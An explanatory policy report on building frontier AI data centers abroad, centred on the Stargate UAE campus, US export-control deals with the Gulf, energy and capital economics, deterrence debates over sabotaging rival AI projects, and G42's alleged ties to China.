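# Relocating national AI projects to allied or third-country territory

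## Why states place AI computing abroad, and who can then interfere with it

A national AI project is an effort by a state, or by companies that the state counts as its own, to build and run the most capable AI models. The computers for these projects have mostly been in the state's own territory. The United States holds about 54 percent of the world's compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centers) for building and running AI models, according to a Synergy Research Group estimate cited in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025). Governments and companies now plan to build some very large data centers in other countries. In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In August 2026 the Washington think tank Brookings began a series of studies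 on the security of such sites with *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

States and their companies have put valuable assets abroad before, including an oil refinery, a canal, nuclear missiles and an atomic weapons program. Some host countries seized the assets, and some rivals treated them as targets.

### What a project consists of

Physically, an AI project is a large electrical installation. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes work by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, who use a cabinet of four servers as their unit. Each cabinet holds 32 graphics processors, which together perform about 128 quadrillion operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would fill more than 3,000 such cabinets. The site also needs transformers, backup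 generators, cooling equipment, fibre links to the developer's offices and customers, and technicians and guards who work there in person.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study which found that neither existing data centers nor the AI companies could keep a determined state from stealing weights. Developers already run this risk at home, and a foreign site adds to it.

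Some parts of an AI data center are much easier to move than others. A smuggler can carry off a standalone Nvidia H100 chip, while Cerebras's WSE-3 is much harder to steal, as Brookings notes. Model weights can be sent over a network. The building and its power supply stay in the host country, under its control.

Developers use the machines for training and inference. Training builds a model from data. The chips process vast amounts of text and other material, often for weeks or months, and adjust the model's weights a little at each step. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. A training cluster can be almost anywhere with enough electricity, provided its chips have fast links to one another, because no user is waiting for an answer. Placing inference machines near users reduces delay and saves bandwidth.

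Training, the work that states most want to guard, is also the work that can be placed most freely. A company that serves customers in Dubai has a commercial reason to keep machines nearby, while one that trains its best model there has gone for the electricity, the money or the politics. The distinction is less clear in practice because developers also run inference for their own research, which Brookings groups with training as especially sensitive. Sources disagree on how the world's compute is now split between training and inference. The International Energy Agency holds that energy use has shifted decisively to inference, but the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI found the trend unclear.

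### Four forms of relocation

In the simplest arrangement, a company builds and runs its own data center in an allied state. The company owns the machines and controls who enters. The host state supplies the land and electricity, and its laws apply to the site. American cloud companies do this across much of Europe and the Americas.

Under a lease-back, the host government or a company close to it builds and owns the site, then leases capacity to the foreign developer. The Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi broadly follows this pattern. The developer commits less of its own capital, but its landlord may answer to that government.

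A state can also merge its project into an ally's, contributing people and findings in return for a share of the results. Britain did this with its atomic research in 1943. The junior partner then has no site of its own for anyone to seize, but the senior partner could stop sharing.

The last form is rental. The developer buys time on someone else's machines in a third country and uses them over a network, as Chinese companies do in Southeast Asia, or it leases racks in a shared hall, which is called colocation. American and Chinese companies sometimes lease space in the same building, according to the national-security publication Lawfare. An intruder there can walk in and plant a spying device near the target's machines without an elaborate hack.

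Nobody has a good count of how common each form is. Richardson and colleagues came closest, with a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States, 537 of which involved another country's government or companies. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of total investment value. Among projects reported as AI projects, the American share was 56 percent by value. The true American share may be much higher, because the researchers could not identify the operators of projects worth 36 percent of the total. Their data collection also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements, and relied on public reports, which cover China poorly.

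### Why projects leave home

Hosts compete for these projects by offering plentiful energy, fast permits and subsidies. The Gulf states also offer capital. Several leading AI developers depend on private investment, and the Emirati and Saudi governments have invested sovereign wealth in AI infrastructure. This capital matters because the sums involved are so large. Brookings cites analysts who expect capital spending by the biggest cloud companies alone to pass a trillion dollars by 2027.

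Other gains are strategic. A site far from a rival may be harder to reach, though distance protects less against missiles than it did against bombers, and very little against hackers. An ally may also protect the site through air defence or extended deterrence (the threat to retaliate for an attack on a friendly state). The state that supplies the chips gains influence too. The Center for a New American Security argued in a report on global compute (CNAS, 2025) that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for how compute is used.

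States also face pressures at home, and in the United States the worst is the wait for electricity. *Large Load Reform* (Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist) reports that developers in some regions need as long as seven years to bring a new data center online. Power plants wait as well. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by Quartz (2026) show that plants built between 2018 and 2024 had spent over four years in the queue, twice as long as those built in 2000–2007. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator gave six grid operators 60 days to prove that their tariffs met its criteria for connecting large customers quickly and protecting other ratepayers.

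Local opposition to data centers has grown at the same time. By October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned them (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). In July, New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause when Governor Kathy Hochul halted state environmental permits for most data centers able to draw 50 megawatts or more. Hochul spoke of a pause of about a year, but the order contains no fixed deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). In early December, a stricter bill was on its way to the governor (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, 2026).

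The bans delay less data center capacity than their number suggests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, checked the affected projects one by one and found that only about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in moratorium areas were likely to be late, compared with 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. This estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, excludes a separate pause in Texas. Developers are also bypassing the grid. Majkut and colleagues cite a forecast of more than 40 gigawatts of data centers with their own power supply, much of it gas. Despite the complaints, the United States still gets power to a site faster than most countries, according to Brookings.

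Moving abroad would not solve every shortage. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), slides from the International Energy Agency, lists gas turbines, transformers, memory chips and advanced chip packaging among the bottlenecks, along with grid connections. A developer in Abu Dhabi draws on the same world supply of chips as one in Ohio. Conditions at home give American companies a reason to build some sites abroad sooner, but much weaker grounds for thinking they have to. Chinese developers face a different problem because American export controls deny them the best chips at home.

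### The parties and the four risks

Four parties can shape what happens to a relocated project. The home state is the one whose project or company has moved abroad, and the host state governs the territory where the project is located. The supplier state controls the export of the chips, whether or not it has a stake in the project. The rival wants the project to fail or wants a copy of it. One government can fill several of these roles. For Stargate UAE, the United States is both the home state and the supplier state. When a Chinese company rents American chips in Malaysia, China is the home state, Malaysia is the host state, and the United States is both the supplier state and the rival.

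The home state and the host state both have a legal claim to the same machines. Richardson and colleagues explain that a state has jurisdiction over conduct on its soil under the territorial principle, and over its own citizens and companies wherever they operate under the nationality principle. The United States and China have both passed laws that compel their companies to hand over data on request, even if it is stored abroad. But a legal claim does not guarantee control. In a dispute, the host could send police to the site and the home state could put pressure on the company's headquarters, so much would depend on which state the company feared more.

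Brookings names four risks of building abroad. The first is theft or sabotage by foreign intelligence services, non-state groups or insiders. The second is foreign jurisdiction. A host may have lawful powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, and even a close ally's laws may not suit the home state. The third is dependency, which builds up more slowly. As a country concentrates more of its computing in one place abroad, the host gains leverage that it can use in a dispute, and the cost of moving out makes that leverage hard to escape. Brookings compares this, with reservations, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. The fourth is physical attack, which no agreement with the host can rule out. Thick walls and air defences are expensive and may still fail against a long campaign of cheap drones or damage to the power supply outside the site.

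Brookings has not yet estimated how likely any of these is, but plans to do so in later papers in the series. Its list also omits the supplier state, presumably because it concerns American projects, whose home government already controls the chips. For other countries' projects, the supplier may have the most leverage. The Maryland and Sandia researchers compare the position to that of an air force that flies jets its country cannot build and depends on a seller who can cut it off. China also has leverage further up the supply chain. The law and policy forum Just Security notes that China controls roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity to refine rare earths, which chips and data centers need, and has already restricted exports.

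### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a theory of how rival states deter one another's AI projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state with vastly superior AI could dominate the others, and that a state that lost control of such an AI would endanger them too. They conclude that rivals will disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and that a government that expects this will not make the bid. Rivals would start by spying on developers' messages, devices and premises, then move to covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, then physical strikes on the same targets, and finally attacks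 on many data centers at once or threats against assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They also see little hope in burying data centers, because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost would rise into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the sites would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

Critics mainly object that MAIM lacks a clear red line. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask at which step a rival is supposed to act. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he expects to take months and to be visible from outside. The research institute MIRI, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), replied that this is about as late as anyone could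 react, and that others expect the process to run too fast for a response. MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, since developers can resume from a saved copy of the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that defences against hacking could become so good that only missiles remain as a threat. A state might then fire on a data center in the mistaken belief that its opponent was training its best model there.

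MIRI's analysis and Wildeford and Delaney's both consider two states, the United States and China, and attribute much of their restraint to fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney think China might hesitate even to launch a cyberattack on an American AI project, because Washington has said it might answer a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons. It is much less clear how Washington would respond if someone set fire to an American AI facility in another country.

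Placing a data center in a third state could make a rival either more or less willing to attack it, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger. An attack would make an enemy of the host, and perhaps of the host's allies, over a dispute that didn't involve them. But the rival would avoid striking a nuclear power's homeland, and the site might be closer to its launchers and less well defended. It might not need to strike at all if it could frighten the host into switching off the power. Mistakes also seem more likely abroad, where companies keep many ordinary inference machines near their customers and a rival would have to distinguish these from a training cluster. Data centers abroad have already been attacked for other reasons. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East during a war that was not about superintelligence.

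## Stargate UAE and the terms of hosting American AI in Abu Dhabi

Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, is the best-known American AI project in the Gulf. It is the first part of a five-gigawatt campus that President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled on May 15, 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest outside the United States. Two days before the unveiling, Washington dropped a Biden-era export rule that would have made a site of this size very hard to build.

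### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on January 13, 2025. The rule would have required a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world and put the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. Eighteen close allies faced no restrictions on chip purchases, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The UAE and Saudi Arabia were not among them. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI*, from the law firm Gibson Dunn, interprets the rule as an attempt to use the US lead in chips as leverage to make developers everywhere work inside a system that Washington could monitor.

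An American cloud company could get a general authorisation to build abroad if it kept at least 50 percent of its AI compute in the United States. It could put no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group.

The 7 percent limit would have mattered most in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the finished cluster will have the computing power of about 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. An American company that owned the whole cluster would have needed the equivalent of 29 million H100s worldwide to stay under the limit. Separate ceilings would have applied to Emirati-owned chips.

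On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Officials promised a replacement, but in October Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) still described the export rules for the best chips as undefined. Meanwhile, the administration negotiated with countries one at a time, and the Gulf states were among the first.

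### What the two governments agreed

The UAE made its main promises in an AI agreement summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). It promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion to parties barred from having it. The agreement supports a wider Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

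The Commerce Department's announcement reserves the compute for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, and says the two governments will tighten identity checks on customers.

Neither government's statement gives a number of chips, and the reported figures come from unnamed officials and others close to the talks. Two of them told Reuters that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030 (Malay Mail, 2025). A fifth would go to G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project, and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. G42's share alone would have three or four times the computing power available to the whole country under the Biden rule. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) put G42's purchases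 over the life of the deal at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s.

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE should hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If the annual quota of 500,000 chips were all GB300s, it would fill about a gigawatt of data centers every year, and G42's fifth would account for 200 megawatts of that.

A one-for-one match is a much looser limit than 7 percent, because on its own it would allow half of the paired capacity to be in the UAE. Someone also has to verify the match, and the White House's summary gives no deadline or method for comparing the power of two data centers. Washington can enforce the promise because it grants the chip licences in stages. According to TechInformed, the Commerce Department approved the first exports, worth several billion dollars, only after the UAE had committed a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States.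 G42 received its own approval in November 2025. The first batch of chips had arrived by about May 2026, according to an Emirati statement in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*.

Saudi Arabia made a similar bargain in the same week. Its counterpart to G42 is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) records the Saudi pledge to invest in the United States, and the accompanying deals included large purchases of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* compares the two agreements. The Emirati agreement included a named campus of a stated size from the start, while the Saudi one was presented mainly as a sum of money. Washington has since treated the two companies much alike.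 *If Compute is the New Oil*, by Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that both got approval for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in late 2025, on strict security and reporting conditions.

### Who builds, owns and runs the cluster

Stargate began in January 2025 as a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build data centers in the United States. Abu Dhabi is its first site abroad. According to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the computers, and Cisco the networking and security equipment. G42 also pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*.

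The partners didn't disclose in their announcements who owns the chips. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably does and lists OpenAI as the user. If so, OpenAI rents them from a company closely tied to the Emirati leadership. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and its shareholders include the ruling family, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the deal, he emphasised operation over ownership, saying that American companies would run the data centers and manage the cloud services. That gives them control of the software and of customers' accounts, but much less control over the building if they fall out with its owner.

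How OpenAI uses the cluster matters as much as who owns it, because training a frontier model there would expose more than serving customers would. In its release, SoftBank Group promises fast inference and national-scale computing. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* discusses government, energy, healthcare and schools, as well as making ChatGPT available across the country. Neither announcement mentions training, but they don't rule it out either, and a gigawatt would provide a lot of inference for a country of around ten million people, even if the cluster also serves its neighbours.

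Reuters puts the cost of the one-gigawatt cluster at $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion. Another reported figure, up to $10 billion, almost certainly excludes the chips, since Epoch estimates the cost of the first 200 megawatts alone at $7.6 billion.

Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts are behind the schedule that the project's backers gave a year ago. In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, promised them for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 people were working on the site at the time. By June, the target had moved to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in late October that G42 still expected a 2026 opening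 but gave no date. By early December, none of the partners had announced that the cluster was running.

Epoch AI's page, updated on November 18, lists the site's current power as zero and projects 200 megawatts for December. The evidence for both figures is weak because Epoch's latest high-resolution satellite image of the site is a year old. Epoch also based the December date partly on a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which was more than a year late. It expects the full gigawatt around January 2028. The other four gigawatts may never be built on the same site because Emirati officials began to redesign the campus after Iran's attacks on the Gulf in 2026.

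### Cheap power, fast power or capital

People most often cite cheap energy as the reason for building in the Gulf. A gigawatt of computers running all year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. If a kilowatt-hour costs 3 cents less in Abu Dhabi than at an American site, the saving is about $263 million a year. Cooling increases both the consumption and the saving. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a paid press release, assumes that a modern Emirati site draws 1.18 watts for every watt its computers use. The cluster would then need 10.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year and save about $310 million.

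The savings are small relative to the cluster's capital cost, which Epoch AI puts at $37.9 billion. Annual savings of $263 million equal 0.7 percent of that cost. If the equipment lasts five years, the savings total $1.3 billion, or about 3.5 percent.

Delay costs more than expensive electricity. Spread evenly over five years, $37.9 billion in capital is about $21 million a day, and a finished cluster loses that value while it waits for a grid connection. On these figures, about 13 days of waiting cancels out a year of savings from cheaper electricity. Financing also matters more than electricity prices, since cutting the annual cost of that capital by one percentage point saves $379 million a year.

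Abu Dhabi has moved fairly quickly so far. Workers began to clear the land on June 9, 2025, so the first 200 megawatts would take 18 months if they open in December 2026. The full gigawatt would take a little over two and a half years if Epoch's date holds. Developers in the most congested parts of the United States can wait seven years for a grid connection, though one with its own gas turbines might build as fast as G42. The project has also already missed a date in the third quarter, so the later dates are uncertain.

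The UAE does not have enough spare electricity for the full five-gigawatt campus. In March 2026 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited by IT Business Net, forecast that all the country's data centers together would use just over 6 terawatt-hours in 2030. Stargate UAE alone could use 10.3 terawatt-hours a year at full load. IT Business Net calculates that the full campus would use almost 30 percent as much electricity as the whole country did in 2025, while *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts the share at a quarter. The campus is due to run on nuclear, solar and gas, and will need new power plants. The UAE's real advantage is probably that its government can provide the land, permits, plants and money together.

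For OpenAI, the biggest attraction may be the money. If G42 pays for the buildings and the chips, OpenAI gets the use of a cluster worth nearly $38 billion without having to raise that sum itself. The UAE could have put all its money into Texas, since MGX, an Emirati fund, was already an investor in the American Stargate when the Abu Dhabi project began. But it wanted computers at home as well, and the Abu Dhabi site looks like one of its conditions for investing.

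### The argument over the deal

Supporters of the deal want American technology to become the standard for much of the world. A government that builds its services on Nvidia's chips, Oracle's cloud and OpenAI's models will find it expensive to switch suppliers. The Commerce Department points out that nearly half of humanity lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE. Yacoubian and Zabin see the Gulf as a way into poorer markets, where China has had the advantage. The UAE has committed $1 billion to AI infrastructure and services in Africa, and G42 leads a similar deal in Vietnam.

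The claim about distance is weaker than it sounds, because a chatbot takes far longer to write an answer than the signal takes to travel. Light in an optical fibre covers 2,000 miles in about 16 milliseconds, and the trip from Virginia to India takes about 50 milliseconds longer. Local machines matter more to governments that want their data kept in the region.

Yacoubian and Zabin also doubt that supplying the technology lets Washington set the rules for its use. They cite TAMM, Abu Dhabi's platform for government services. G42 built it with Microsoft and OpenAI, but the emirate decides how to govern with it. Abu Dhabi and Dubai also run AI surveillance networks that draw on thousands of cameras, and the UAE punishes dissent severely. More compute could make such systems more capable, regardless of who made the chips.

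Supporters also argue that a refusal would help China. Chinese suppliers offer less advanced chips but attach fewer conditions, and China leads in open models, which anyone can download and run. A Gulf state that Washington turned away could build on those. The deal included a promise to cut AI ties with China, and G42 had already sold its Chinese holdings under American pressure. Yet CSIS finds that the Gulf states continue to hedge between the two powers, and American officials fear that chips will leak through the same Chinese connections. The threat to turn to China is also credible only if China has enough chips to spare.

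Opponents would rather keep the computers in the United States, and one essay is titled *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*. Their best argument is that the United States could become dependent on the region, a risk that Brookings lists. Yacoubian and Zabin compare this dependence to the reliance on oil that tied Washington to the region's security for decades. They note that drone strikes on two Saudi oil facilities in 2019 disrupted nearly half the kingdom's production, and that damage to four cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Iran has since named Stargate UAE as a potential target.

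On paper, the Emirati matching investment gives the United States a gigawatt for each one it places in Abu Dhabi, but this answers the objection only if the money pays for data centers that nobody else would have built. Where the shortage in the United States is of grid connections, more capital won't shorten the queue. A better reply is that one gigawatt is small beside the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expected to come online in 2027, and that losing a regional inference site would hurt customers without stopping American research. The objection is stronger against five gigawatts, or against a cluster that trains OpenAI's best models.

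IEEE ComSoc describes a UAE campaign to win the deal in which Emirati officials pledged the $1.4 trillion, entertained American technology executives at a palace, and used $2 billion of cryptocurrency from World Liberty Financial, a Trump family venture, for an investment. This makes it harder to take the administration's assessment of the terms on trust, though it doesn't prove that they are bad for the United States.

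### Leverage in both directions

Abu Dhabi controls the site's land, electricity and permits, and probably owns the machines through G42. Its money also gives it influence well beyond the UAE. Regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion when OpenAI signed a set of agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). If OpenAI needs Abu Dhabi's capital, it has a reason to avoid disputes over the hosting terms.

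Washington's strongest leverage is the chip licence. This leverage was greatest before the first delivery, when G42 had buildings under construction but no chips to put in them. It weakens with each shipment but recovers as the chips age. Epoch AI's projections imply that the later 800 megawatts will deliver about 75 percent more computing power per megawatt than the first 200, presumably because they will use newer chips. If a host seized the first machines and lost its licences, its cluster would fall further behind each year.

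The United States can also cut off access to American AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. Users in allied countries also lost access, which showed them that it depends on the US government as well as the company selling the model. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the wider arrangement a licensing system in practice.

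Abu Dhabi is increasing its exposure to this kind of decision. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a pilot in which OpenAI's models help officials check applications against government rules, beginning with food imports. Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments, and a G42 subsidiary, Inception42, has signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government, businesses and schools. The food import pilot runs on chips inside the UAE, which protects it from a severed undersea cable but not from an order to OpenAI to switch off the model.

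Both sides would harm their own interests by using their power. A host that seized one data center would deter other tenants, and the Gulf states have long marketed themselves to investors as safe havens. Each time Washington withdraws a model or delays a licence, it gives customers a reason to keep a Chinese open model in reserve, since nobody can recall a downloaded model.

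## G42's Chinese ties and the risk that chips or models leak

Before G42, an Abu Dhabi company, became a partner of the US government, it bought Chinese equipment for its data centers and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. American officials feared that chips or AI models sent to G42 would end up in China. The company says it has cut those ties, and since November 2025 the US government has allowed it to buy tens of thousands of advanced chips.

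### What G42 is and who controls it

Group 42 Holding (G42) owns companies that cover most of what an AI industry needs. Khazna builds data centers, Core42 sells cloud computing, and other subsidiaries work in health care, space technology and data analysis. Its health company, M42, has collected about 700,000 DNA samples for a national genome project. These details come from CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, which four researchers wrote after a visit in late 2024. The Emirati government paid travel costs for some of the delegation but had no say in the text.

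G42 is not an ordinary private company, since its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also oversees sovereign wealth reportedly worth $1.5 trillion. Its American shareholders include Silver Lake, which bought a minority stake for about $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft, which invested later. In July 2026 G42 was considering selling shares to more American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). It has reason to hurry because, under a rule set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), G42 and Core42 can import chips without a licence until April 6, 2027, by which time they must become US companies or apply again. The rule does not define a US company, and changing G42's legal home would not by itself remove Sheikh Tahnoon.

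G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up his American citizenship to become an Emirati. He previously held senior posts at Pegasus, a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati company that made spyware and surveillance tools. DarkMatter dissolved after a public scandal in 2019, and CSIS notes that G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it.

### The allegations and G42's answers

A G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Some of it came from Huawei, a telecoms and chip company under US sanctions. G42's $10 billion investment arm, 42X Fund, held shares in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It also held stakes in the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor, both former Huawei businesses.

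The New York Times reported in November 2023 that US officials feared G42 could pass American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government, according to The Decoder's summary. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon in person. G42's Talal Al Kaissi replied that the company complied fully with regulations and was working with Microsoft to replace its old Chinese hardware, Fortune (2023) reported.

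In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. Companies on that list cannot receive American technology without government permission. Gallagher accused Xiao of links to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military and its human rights abuses. He also cited G42's relationship with BGI, a Chinese genetics group with subsidiaries already on the list, and warned that Huawei could use G42's cloud services to get around export controls.

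G42 categorically denied the "supposed connections" to the Chinese government and its military industry, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). It called partnerships with Chinese companies standard practice in the industry, and said its strategy since 2022 had been to avoid them in advanced technology. That date is hard to reconcile with its other statements. By its own account, G42 kept its ByteDance shares until November 2023, and Al Kaissi said that same month that the company was still replacing Chinese hardware.

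A more serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 gave Huawei technology that China used to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. Two sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the software, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 dismissed the claims as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources with questionable motives, according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

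Some later accounts go further than the evidence. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* describes the missile software as American technology, which would imply a breach of export controls. Neither Middle East Eye nor The Week mentions an American origin in its summary of the story. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours stricter controls, calls the report unconfirmed in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) but still wants the government to consider revoking licences.

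The public evidence is uneven. G42 has admitted to the Huawei equipment and the Chinese shareholdings, and Xiao has confirmed that he changed citizenship. The missile story depends on unnamed officials describing secret intelligence. Gallagher made his accusations under his own name, but his letter does not reproduce the documents he relied on for the claims about Xiao's network. None of these sources describes G42 passing on a controlled American chip.

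### How far the break with China went

Xiao told the Financial Times in December 2023, "We cannot work with both sides." G42 told CSIS that it had sold its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023, and its investment arm said in February 2024 that it had left China altogether. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also oversees. CSIS considers this closer to a reorganisation than a true divestment. A passive stake in ByteDance doesn't give anyone access to a data center, so the transfer matters mainly as a sign of how Tahnoon interprets a promise to divest.

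There is better evidence that the Huawei equipment was removed. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had visited G42's sites and watched workers take it out. G42 gave up less than the headline figure, since much of the hardware had already lost a good deal of its value, as a G42 representative admitted. China did not complain publicly, although it has retaliated against other countries for similar removals. CSIS suggests that the two governments may have had a quiet understanding, but it has no direct evidence of one.

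Other Emirati companies did not follow G42. In February 2024, the state-owned telecoms company e&, which held 40 percent of Khazna in 2021, signed a new memorandum with Huawei that covered data centers. A senior Emirati strategist told researchers that a complete break with China was "anathema" to the country's policymakers.

American intelligence was also involved in G42's reform. In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi to judge whether Washington could trust the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. His role grew to include relaying to Emirati officials what they had to change. The assignment reportedly eased American suspicions. He presumably saw far more than any journalist could, but he was also assessing reforms he had helped arrange.

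### Microsoft's agreement and the chip licences

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board (Fortune, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024). Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a positive development because it pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024).

The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement between Microsoft and G42. The two governments were closely consulted on the text but are not parties to it. Microsoft wrote in a later account of its Emirati investments that the agreement binds both companies to meet or exceed American standards for physical security and cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and checks on customers. The agreement also reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and requires G42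 to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or with militaries.

Microsoft has a conflict of interest in supervising G42. It owns part of the group, rents data centers from it and plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. If it found a breach, it would have to weigh its duty under the agreement against that business. Smith's board seat should help Microsoft learn about problems, but it doesn't give Microsoft control of G42.

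The US government licensed chips for Microsoft's own data centers before it licensed any for G42. Under President Biden, Microsoft brought in the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. In September 2025 the Trump administration let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more as GB300s, each of which does the work of several A100s. The first licenses under the May 2025 campus deal came in October and included nothing for G42, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Middle East Eye.

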